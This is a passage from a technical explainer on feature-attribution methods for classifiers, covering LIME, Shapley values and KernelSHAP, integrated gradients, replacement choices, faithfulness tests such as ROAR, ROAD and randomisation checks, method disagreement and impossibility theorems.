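The alarm has only four possible copies: both signs visible, either one hidden, or both hidden. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, LIME gives each sign 0.5. If hiding a sign halves a copy's weight, each gets 0.33, and if it cuts the weight to a tenth, each gets 0.09. As the neighbourhood shrinks, LIME's values approach 0, the value occlusion gives. The result therefore depends largely on how the user defines "nearby", and no definition is obviously correct. LIME also doesn't always satisfy completeness. In the equal-weight fit, the linear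 model predicts a score of 1.25 for the original login, although the alarm's real score is 1.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players who had cooperated to earn it. To explain a classifier, the features become the players and the score becomes the payoff. The Shapley value of feature i is

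φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S of features that does not include i.

Here d is the number of features and |S| is the number in the group S. The value function v(S) is the model's output when the features in S are kept and the rest are replaced. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when features are added one at a time in random order. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which the features can be added.

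The alarm's two signs, an unfamiliar country and failed passwords, can be added in either order. Whichever comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each sign therefore contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5. Occlusion measures only what a sign adds when the other is already present, so it gives both signs 0.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, and a player's share in two games added together is the sum of that player's shares in each. Lundberg and Lee built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this result. They argued that several existing methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, explain a model as a sum of one number per feature, and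 that only Shapley values give this sum three desirable properties. These are completeness, zero credit for missing features, and consistency, which means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every group as before.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi showed that those three properties are not quite enough to single out Shapley values. A rule that always adds the features in the same fixed order also satisfies all three, so equal treatment has to be required separately. More importantly, they pointed out that the proof of uniqueness applies only after someone has chosen v, and different choices of v give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

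### Why exact values are expensive, and how KernelSHAP estimates them

Every feature can be in or out of a group, so d features form 2ᵈ groups. Ten features give 1,024 groups, 20 give about a million and 30 give over a billion. If each v(S) is an average over 100 replacement values, 20 features require about 100 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features. A small image has 50,176 pixels, so programs combine them into superpixels and then estimate instead of calculating exactly.

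One way to estimate is to draw random orders and average the contributions. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead uses LIME's linear fit with a particular set of weights. A group S gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of different groups of that size. With four features, each group of one or three gets 1/4 and each group of two gets 1/8. The formula gives the empty group and the full group infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the score exactly in both cases and so guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit over all groups with these weights yields exactly the Shapley values. For the alarm, the fit must choose two numbers that add up to 1 while each comes as close as possible to 1, the score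 with one sign alone. The answer is 0.5 and 0.5.

In practice, KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the groups, so its attributions vary with the random seed. Faster methods exploit the structure of particular models. TreeSHAP computes exact values for collections of decision trees. DeepSHAP passes approximate values backwards through a neural network, layer by layer, but its results can depend on how the network is built. For example, Sundararajan and Najmi take the product x₁x₂x₃ with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. Each feature should get 1/3, but if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, DeepSHAP gives them 1/4 each and x₃ 1/2.

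### Two complete methods that disagree

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can use the same baseline, both satisfy completeness, and on the alarm both give 0.5 and 0.5. They come apart on the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂²

for the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The difference to divide is 1.

Integrated gradients raises both features together along the line (α, α). The gradient for x₁ is x₂², which equals α² on this line and averages 1/3. The gradient for x₂ is 2x₁x₂, which equals 2α² and averages 2/3. The attributions are therefore 1/3 and 2/3.

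The Shapley method switches each feature from 0 to 1 in a single step. Switching only one feature leaves the product at 0, so the feature switched second gets credit for the full increase of 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature an attribution of 1/2.

Both results are correct. Integrated gradients measures how much each feature contributes as both increase together, and x₂ gets twice the credit because it is squared. Shapley values measure the effect of changing each feature directly from its baseline to its full value, where the square makes no difference because 1² = 1. If the features are either present or absent, such as a login from a new country, the intermediate values on the diagonal have no meaning and Shapley values seem the better choice. There is a case for integrated gradients when a feature can increase gradually, such as a dose.

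Sundararajan and Najmi describe the difference between integrated gradients and Shapley values geometrically. With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal, while Shapley values average the two routes along the edges. If each feature is split into many small steps taken in random order, the Shapley values approach integrated gradients. In their example, the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46.

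Such differences are common outside textbook functions. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical feature rankings. A clinician with two conflicting heatmaps therefore cannot assume that one of the programs is faulty.

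### What should replace a missing feature?

Most classifiers cannot run with a feature left out, so v(S) needs substitute values. A single baseline is the simplest source. The alternatives average over many substitutes drawn from data, in one of two ways:

- Marginal replacement draws the missing features from their overall distribution, whatever the known features are.
- Conditional replacement draws them from their distribution among cases that share the known features' values.

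If the features are independent, the two give the same result. If they are correlated, conditional replacement can credit a feature that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a model of two yes-or-no features that always have the same value. Suppose a hospital's model flags patients likely to miss appointments, and it uses only whether they live in a certain postcode. Half of all patients live there. Everyone in that postcode belongs to one ethnic group, and nobody elsewhere does. The score is 1 for patients in the postcode and 0 for the others, so the average is 0.5. For a patient who lives there, the remaining 0.5 has to be divided between postcode and ethnic group.

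Under marginal replacement, knowing the patient's ethnicity doesn't change the expected score, because the program still draws the postcode from the whole population. Ethnicity gets 0 and the postcode gets 0.5. Under conditional replacement, knowing the patient's ethnicity also reveals the postcode, so knowing either feature raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole 0.5, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over the two possible orders.

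*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a further proposal, by Frye and colleagues, to count only the orders in which causes are added before their effects. If the hospital's analyst decides that ethnicity influences where people live, ethnicity is always added first and receives all the credit.

| Way of computing v and the average | Postcode (read by the model) | Ethnicity (never read) |
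|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional replacement | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional, ethnicity always first | 0 | 0.5 |

All three rows explain the same score from the same model. A patient who saw the second row might wrongly accuse the hospital of feeding ethnicity into its software. A hospital that published only the first row could suggest that ethnicity had nothing to do with the outcome, even though the model flags every member of one group and nobody else. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, see conditional values as a tool for finding this kind of hidden dependence, but acknowledge that simpler checks can find it too. Here, comparing the two groups' average scores would reveal it.

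Conditional values also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose warning signs are so rare that the alarm's average score is close to 0, and the log has a second column that always repeats the failed-password sign but that the alarm does not read. Each sign gets about 0.5 if the analyst leaves this column out, but each of the three features gets about 0.33 if the analyst includes it. The country then loses a third of its credit, although neither the alarm nor the login has changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures.

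#### The case for each choice

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement because they think an attribution should describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. Someone can change one input without changing the others, even if the inputs are closely linked in the world. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and test each on a task that suits it.

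A test of how well Shapley values explain the model used loan records. Applicants could set up to ten features to the average, in the order of their Shapley values. Following the marginal values lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional ones. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the amount the model's output changes when the feature is set to the average. A test of how well the values explain the data used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional values found more of the 40, because the model had picked a few genes from each correlated set and conditional replacement assigned some of their importance to the others. In a third example, a model predicted deaths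 among 25,535 people without using body mass index. Conditional values still made the index important because it is correlated with waist circumference, which the model did use.

Each choice also has a technical weakness. Marginal replacement creates impossible combinations, such as the "teenage grandmothers" of *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), and the model's output for them may be arbitrary because it was not trained on such cases. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this weakness. The attackers built models that discriminated against real people but not on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the attributions looked fair.

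Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs but requires an estimate of how every group of features depends on every other. With continuous measurements, the data may contain no other patient with exactly the same values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value is unique, a direct calculation from the data gives all features the same attribution. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model ignored seven of the ten features. Conditional replacement gave all seven nonzero attributions, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made the attributions of all ten features equal.

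Saying that an explanation uses SHAP does not specify whether it uses conditional or marginal replacement, and software does not always make the choice visible. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP approximates them by assuming that features are independent, which means using marginal replacement. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation better than the definition. TreeSHAP offers a version of each. The dispute is still open, so *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both kinds of value in its audit of models trained on US census data.

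### Do Shapley values measure importance?

Kumar and colleagues also raise objections that apply even when features are independent. One is that people cannot tell from a positive value what to do. Take a model with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², in a population where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets the maximum score of 2, and the feature gets +2. Raising x further, as the positive value might suggest, would lower the score, and so would reducing x.

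Another objection concerns models that multiply features. If independent features average 0 and the model is their product, every feature gets the same share. With x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5. This is defensible, because setting either feature to its average would make the product 0, but it hides that one value is a hundred times the other. Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the requirement that a feature's shares add when games are added, which suits models that are sums but has little intuitive justification elsewhere.

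They also draw on philosophical work about how people explain things. Suppose a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. If the temperature is right and the beetle has both mutations, people would cite the temperature, because the beetle would still have grown long wings without one of the mutations. With a baseline in which all three factors are absent, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranks the temperature first, which weakens the objection, but the mutations still share a third of the credit even though neither was necessary.

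Chen and colleagues' reply covers only the choice between marginal and conditional replacement, so it doesn't answer these objections. The objections seem to me to be reasons to interpret the numbers carefully rather than proof that the numbers are wrong.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make the stronger claim that the concept of Shapley-value attribution is itself flawed. They look for the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A feature that belongs to no such set is irrelevant to the prediction. They checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in about one in ten combinations of function and input (105,184 of 1,048,544).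 In 1.9% of the functions, an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give an example with two binary features, x₁ and x₂. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. All four inputs are equally likely, so marginal and conditional replacement give the same values. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, yet its Shapley value is 0, while that of x₂ is 0.25.

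The Shapley value of x₁ is zero because two effects cancel. The average output is 0.75. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1, if x₂ is still unknown, but lowers it by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1, if x₂ is already known. Shapley values correctly divide the difference between this output and the average, and a defender can answer that they were never meant to identify what guarantees the output. That answer does not justify the common practice of presenting SHAP values as a ranking of importance, because a reader of this ranking would conclude that x₁ did not matter.

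*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) discusses the objection that the critics use only toy examples, and Létoffé and colleagues construct continuous models with the same fault. These constructions prove that such models can have the fault, but they do not show how often it occurs in trained medical or security classifiers.

Létoffé and colleagues would keep Shapley values but replace the value function, which they consider at fault. In their version, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. In their example, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, while the alarm's two signs still get 0.5 each. On eleven datasets, they compared the top five features under the new scores and under SHAP, measuring overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of flowers and 0 for images of handwritten digits. This confirms that the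 two scores measure different things, but gives no independent evidence of which one users need. For complex models, checking a guarantee over every possible input takes too long, so their software checks only a sample of inputs, and the guarantee holds only for that sample.

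## How can one test whether an attribution reflects the model?

For the login alarm, anyone can check an attribution against the formula. For a deep network, nobody knows the correct attribution. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) remark in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, if we knew which inputs mattered, we would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore change the input, the network or the training data in a known way and check whether the score or the attribution responds as it should. Comparing a heatmap with a radiologist's outline of the disease cannot replace these tests, because the outline shows where the disease is, which may not be what the network used.

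### Deleting and inserting features

In a deletion test, a program removes features in order of attribution, highest first, and records the score at each step. If the attribution reflects what the network relies on, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the top features first, so the score should rise quickly. The area under each score curve gives a single number for comparing methods.

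Two similar measures come from text classification. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the top features are removed, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top features are kept, and should be low. Both sound like reasonable definitions of faithfulness, but they can favour opposite explanations. Suppose a larger alarm gives 0.6 points if the country is unfamiliar, if there were failed passwords, or both, and another 0.4 if the login came at an odd hour. All three signs are present, so the score is 1. Two explanations each name a single sign:

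| Explanation | Score with only this sign | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without this sign | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar country | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Odd hour | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The country ranks above the odd hour on sufficiency but below it on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. The third is infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in score that the attributions predict when a tester alters the input and the actual change.

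Which attribution scores best on infidelity depends on the alterations the tester chooses. For the original two-sign alarm, attributions of 0 and 0 score best if the tester hides one sign at a time. If the tester always hides both, any pair that adds up to 1 scores best. If the tester hides the country alone, the passwords alone and both together equally often, the best pair is 0.33 and 0.33. Sarpong and Commey give Yeh and colleagues' general formula for the attribution that minimises infidelity under any given set of alterations.

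Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" leaves some choices open, which have to be made according to the purpose of the explanation. This seems right for the alarm. An analyst needs comprehensiveness to check whether the odd hour made a difference, and sufficiency to check whether the unfamiliar country alone would have been enough for a high score.

### Why a damaged image misleads

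A more basic problem with all of these tests is that the score may fall after a deletion either because the missing pixels were important or because the network is responding to the damage. Training fits a network to whole photographs or X-rays, and nothing constrains its output for an image full of grey holes, which add edges and textures that were not in its training images.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They started with a network that correctly classified 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They trained a new network from scratch on images damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so the first network failed mainly because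 the images were unfamiliar.

They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, deleting features in this order still reduced accuracy quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the deletions reached the four informative features.

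### Retraining after removal

ROAR (remove and retrain) computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. It then trains new networks on the altered images. The more accuracy drops, the better the attribution has identified informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks at each removal level.

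The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random or using a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. Two SmoothGrad variants did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

ROAR has faults that weaken this apparently strong evidence against the attribution methods. It tests a new network, not the one that produced the attributions. If two features carry the same information, the new network can use whichever one remains, so removing a feature the original network relied on may not lower its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both points.

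*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that ROAR has a more serious fault. A method can do badly on the test because it outlines the object well. If an attribution traces a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. To measure how much the shape reveals, the researchers trained a network only on the masks, black-and-white images marking which pixels had been removed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the masks alone gave an accuracy of almost 80%, compared with 85% for the full photographs.

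Their replacement, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the holes so that they are hard to spot. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one), plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves for all of them together. Because the filled images look more natural, the original network can classify them without retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

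ROAD also made the results more consistent. A tester can remove the most important pixels first, hoping for a large drop in accuracy, or the least important first, hoping for a small one. With a uniform fill, the two orders produced unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods (rank correlation −0.01). The SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients came last of four variants in one order and first in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Rankings with and without retraining had barely agreed before, but correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other with the new fill.

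However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurred maps. In an earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, but the difference disappeared once the researchers smoothed their maps. Removing a whole patch destroys information that scattered removals leave in the neighbouring pixels, so a map may score well partly because it is blurred.

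### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), removes what the network has learned, rather than changing the image, and checks whether the attribution changes. The first test replaces the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The second shuffles the training labels, so that a photograph of a shoe might carry the label "shirt", and trains a network until it has memorised them. If a map stays the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned from the real labels.

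The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two failed methods hardly changed however many layers were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. When the group kept the sign of each attribution, positive or negative, the ranking of pixels lost all similarity to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps stayed similar when the group ignored the signs, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. Multiplying by the input lets the image show through. On an X-ray, a map like this could still show the ribs and heart even if the network had learned nothing about pneumonia.

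Later work disputes how much the test shows. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed when the paper used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how the tester randomises the weights. It also suggests that random weights may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change for reasons unrelated to what the network had learned.

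The test is best treated as a minimum requirement, because a program that ignored the image and used the network's weights to generate random numbers would pass. Failing is more informative, at least for the task on which the method failed, because a developer cannot find faults in a network using a map that does not depend on it.

### Planting a known shortcut

Testers can also create a case in which they know part of the answer. They might add a small marker to the corner of every pneumonia X-ray in the training set, train a classifier, and then put the marker on healthy X-rays. If the pneumonia score jumps, the classifier is using the marker, and a faithful attribution should rank it near the top. The check on healthy X-rays is needed because the classifier might have ignored the marker. Testers can train a second classifier without markers to see whether the method also highlights the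 marker when it doesn't matter. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text, by Bastings and colleagues, that plants particular words as shortcuts.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested attributions using known edits to sentences. It examined features inside a small language model, GPT-2 Small, rather than the model's raw input, using 100 pairs of sentences that differed only in one expression of sentiment. Attributions were scored on how well they distinguished the internal features that had changed from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.792 when a clause with a clear sentiment was added to a neutral sentence, but 0.520 when the only sentiment word was deleted from a sentence. In this experiment, at least, attributions could reveal additions but not deletions.

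Planting a shortcut gives more direct evidence than any other test here, but only about shortcuts like the planted one. The tester knows what to look for, while a developer examining heatmaps from a new classifier does not. Some shortcuts also have no specific location in the image. If one hospital's scanner produces slightly higher contrast across the whole image, a heatmap cannot show this by highlighting a region.

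### When methods disagree

Without a trusted test, practitioners often run several attribution methods and compare them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers could not be compared between methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

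The group turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. Method A ranks prior offences first (+), age second (−) and length of stay in jail third (+). Method B ranks prior offences first (−), length of stay second (+) and age third (−).

| Measure | What it compares | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1 |
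| Rank agreement | Share also in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same relative order | 0.67 |

The same two explanations agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure.

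Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on news texts, photographs and two tables of personal data. For a neural network that predicted reoffending risk from seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. For news texts, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they used the same superpixels, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

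The group then showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. There was little consensus, although participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

One response has been to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanations to the training objective, so that a developer can control how much they differ. This makes an application more consistent, but it does not show that the shared answer is right, because methods that share an assumption can also share an error. In one test by Xie and Al-Moubayed, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had rank correlations with one another of 0.42 to 0.80. But when the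 researchers altered each internal feature and measured the effect on the language model, the correlations between attributions and the size of the effect were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of the methods reliably predicted its direction. Part of the gap may arise because the attributions explained a small classifier attached to the model, while the researchers measured effects on the model's own output.

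Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported disagreements between attribution methods reveal little about the model, because the methods calculate different quantities. They advise analysts to check, in order, whether both methods explain the same score over the same features, whether both use the same baseline and replace features in the same way, and how much of the difference comes from sampling error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks needs another explanation. Some will remain, since theorems show that no method can have every desirable property.

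### Stability and who is to blame for its absence

Many researchers also expect similar inputs to receive similar attributions. They usually test this by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the attribution changes. Sarpong and Commey cite attacks in which a change too small to see leaves the prediction almost the same but transforms the attribution map.

The alarm shows how this can happen. Moving from (0.5, 0.49) to (0.5, 0.51) raises the score only from 0.99 to 1, but the gradient for each sign drops from 1 to 0. The gradient is correct at both points, and the abrupt change comes from the alarm's cap.

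In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that stability tests often count faults of the network against the attribution method. When they added faint noise to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, although they would have looked the same to people. If the network's output changes, the attribution that explains it should change too. They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the network also gives them similar scores for the predicted class. To find such inputs, they train a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that learn to produce realistic images, on about 1,500 copies of one image. They then measure the average distance between the attribution for the original image and those for the generated images.

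The new measure was tested on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained network for each. The well-trained X-ray network had an accuracy of 94.5%, and the badly trained one 76.5%. An existing stability measure ranked guided backpropagation third for the well-trained X-ray network and last for the badly trained one, while the new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset.

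This supports the claim that older tests don't separate the effects of the method from those of the network, but a constant ranking is not necessarily correct. Two inputs can also receive the same score for different reasons. The logins (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1, the first because of the country and the second because of the passwords, so a faithful attribution must distinguish them. The new measure limits this problem by keeping the generated images close to the original, but it can still penalise a method for correct attributions.

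An attribution method can also be stable without being faithful to the model. A method that always produced a blank map, for example, would be perfectly stable. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients had higher fidelity and lower stability than SmoothGrad. They measured fidelity by removing random groups of features and comparing the drop in score with the group's total attribution.

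If the network causes the instability, one remedy is to train it differently. In March 2026 Bhusal and colleagues compared maps from networks trained normally, adversarially, and adversarially with a smoothing layer, using 1,000 test images that all three had classified correctly. For the plain gradient on CIFAR-10, a concentration index that rises as a map uses fewer pixels went from 0.49 to 0.68 with adversarial training and 0.67 with smoothing added. A measure of how much maps change relative to the output, where lower is better, rose from 2.33 to 2.55 with adversarial training and 2.54 with smoothing added. Smoothing therefore reversed almost none of the increase, although it reversed more on two other datasets. In every comparison, for both the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the normally trained network had the best value on this measure. The group reports that faithfulness,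 measured with ROAD, did not suffer. But given the lost accuracy described earlier, a hospital using such training would get more concentrated maps and more wrong diagnoses.

### Which tests agree

The two best-known tests agree about some methods and not others:

| Method | Randomisation (Adebayo and colleagues) | ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed | No better than random |
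| Integrated gradients | Mixed | No better than random |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed | No better than random |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Not tested |

Only guided backpropagation does badly on both tests. The plain gradient's two results are compatible, because a map can depend on the network's weights without finding the pixels whose removal would most reduce a newly trained network's accuracy. Grad-CAM did well in the later ROAR experiment, but ROAR favours blurred maps, so that result is hard to interpret. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and this version barely separated the methods.

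The two tests that agree most closely are ROAD and the version of ROAR that uses the same fill. They are nearly identical except for retraining, so their agreement mainly shows that retraining is unnecessary. Tests that differ more in design tend to give different results. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. A supplier can therefore usually find a test on which its preferred method does well, so an auditor should ask for results on tests chosen in advance.

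### What a report should state

In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for any study that relies on attributions. The first three items cover the model and the exact score explained, what counts as a feature and how the map is displayed, and the baseline. The next four cover how the method replaces missing features, which path or sample of groups it uses, which axioms it satisfies, and how much the result varies with sampling and random seeds. The last three cover the outcome of a randomisation test, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known faults that could affect the case.

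A complete entry can be short. One example describes an integrated-gradients map that explains the predicted class's score before its conversion to a probability, using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline and 200 steps, which keeps the numerical error below 1%. With these details, another laboratory can reproduce the map or see why its own differs. Most of the items take almost no effort to report, and without them a heatmap in a medical or security study is hard to check.

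The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and a study could complete all ten items for an attribution that is wrong. Short answers can also omit important details. The survey that contains the checklist lists integrated gradients as passing both randomisation tests, but Adebayo and colleagues found that the result depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. Without signs, the attributions barely changed when the network's weights were randomised. A radiologist looking at a heatmap that shows only the size of each attribution would need to know this.

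## What has been proved about the limits of attribution?

When one attribution method fails a test, a better one might still pass. Mathematicians have therefore asked how much anyone could learn about a classifier from attributions computed without error. This depends largely on what the reader already knows about the classifier.

### Opposite models with the same attribution

In an earlier example from Kumar and colleagues, a feature had a positive Shapley value although raising it would have lowered the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with other functions too. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

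The idea of the proof needs only one feature. Take a model that scores patients on a single laboratory value with five equally common levels. The patient to explain is at level 3, and the model could be any of these three:

| Level | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 (the patient) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

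With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at the patient's score minus the baseline score. All three models have an average score of 0.5, so SHAP gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for each. Integrated gradients with level 1 as the baseline gives 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for each. Suppose a doctor asks whether a rise to level 4 would raise the score. In model A the score would go up by 0.2, in model B it would go down by 0.4, and in model C it would stay the same. The doctor cannot tell from either attribution which of these would happen.

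Model B is model A with the scores at levels 4 and 5 swapped. The change at level 4 reverses the answer to the doctor's question, and the change at level 5 restores the average. The theorem applies to any class of models that allows such compensating changes. Neural networks allow them, since even a small ReLU network can join the points in the table with straight lines. Linear models do not, because a positive attribution for a patient with an above-average level means the line slopes upwards.

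The argument extends to many features because SHAP and integrated gradients are linear in the model. If a model adds up one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function, so the same swap works for every feature separately.

The formal version concerns any test that takes the attributions and answers "yes" or "no", possibly with some randomness. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "yes" among all models in the class for which "yes" is correct. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "no" among those for which "no" is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

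sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

In the example, any test is given the same number for models A and B, so it must return "yes" with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so the two add up to at most 1. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin achieves exactly 1.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Just above level 3 the slope is 0.2 in model A and −0.4 in model B, which answers the doctor's question for small increases. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should first define their question exactly, and that running the model several times can then work better than a complex attribution method. Here, one run at level 4 would answer the doctor's question.

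### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

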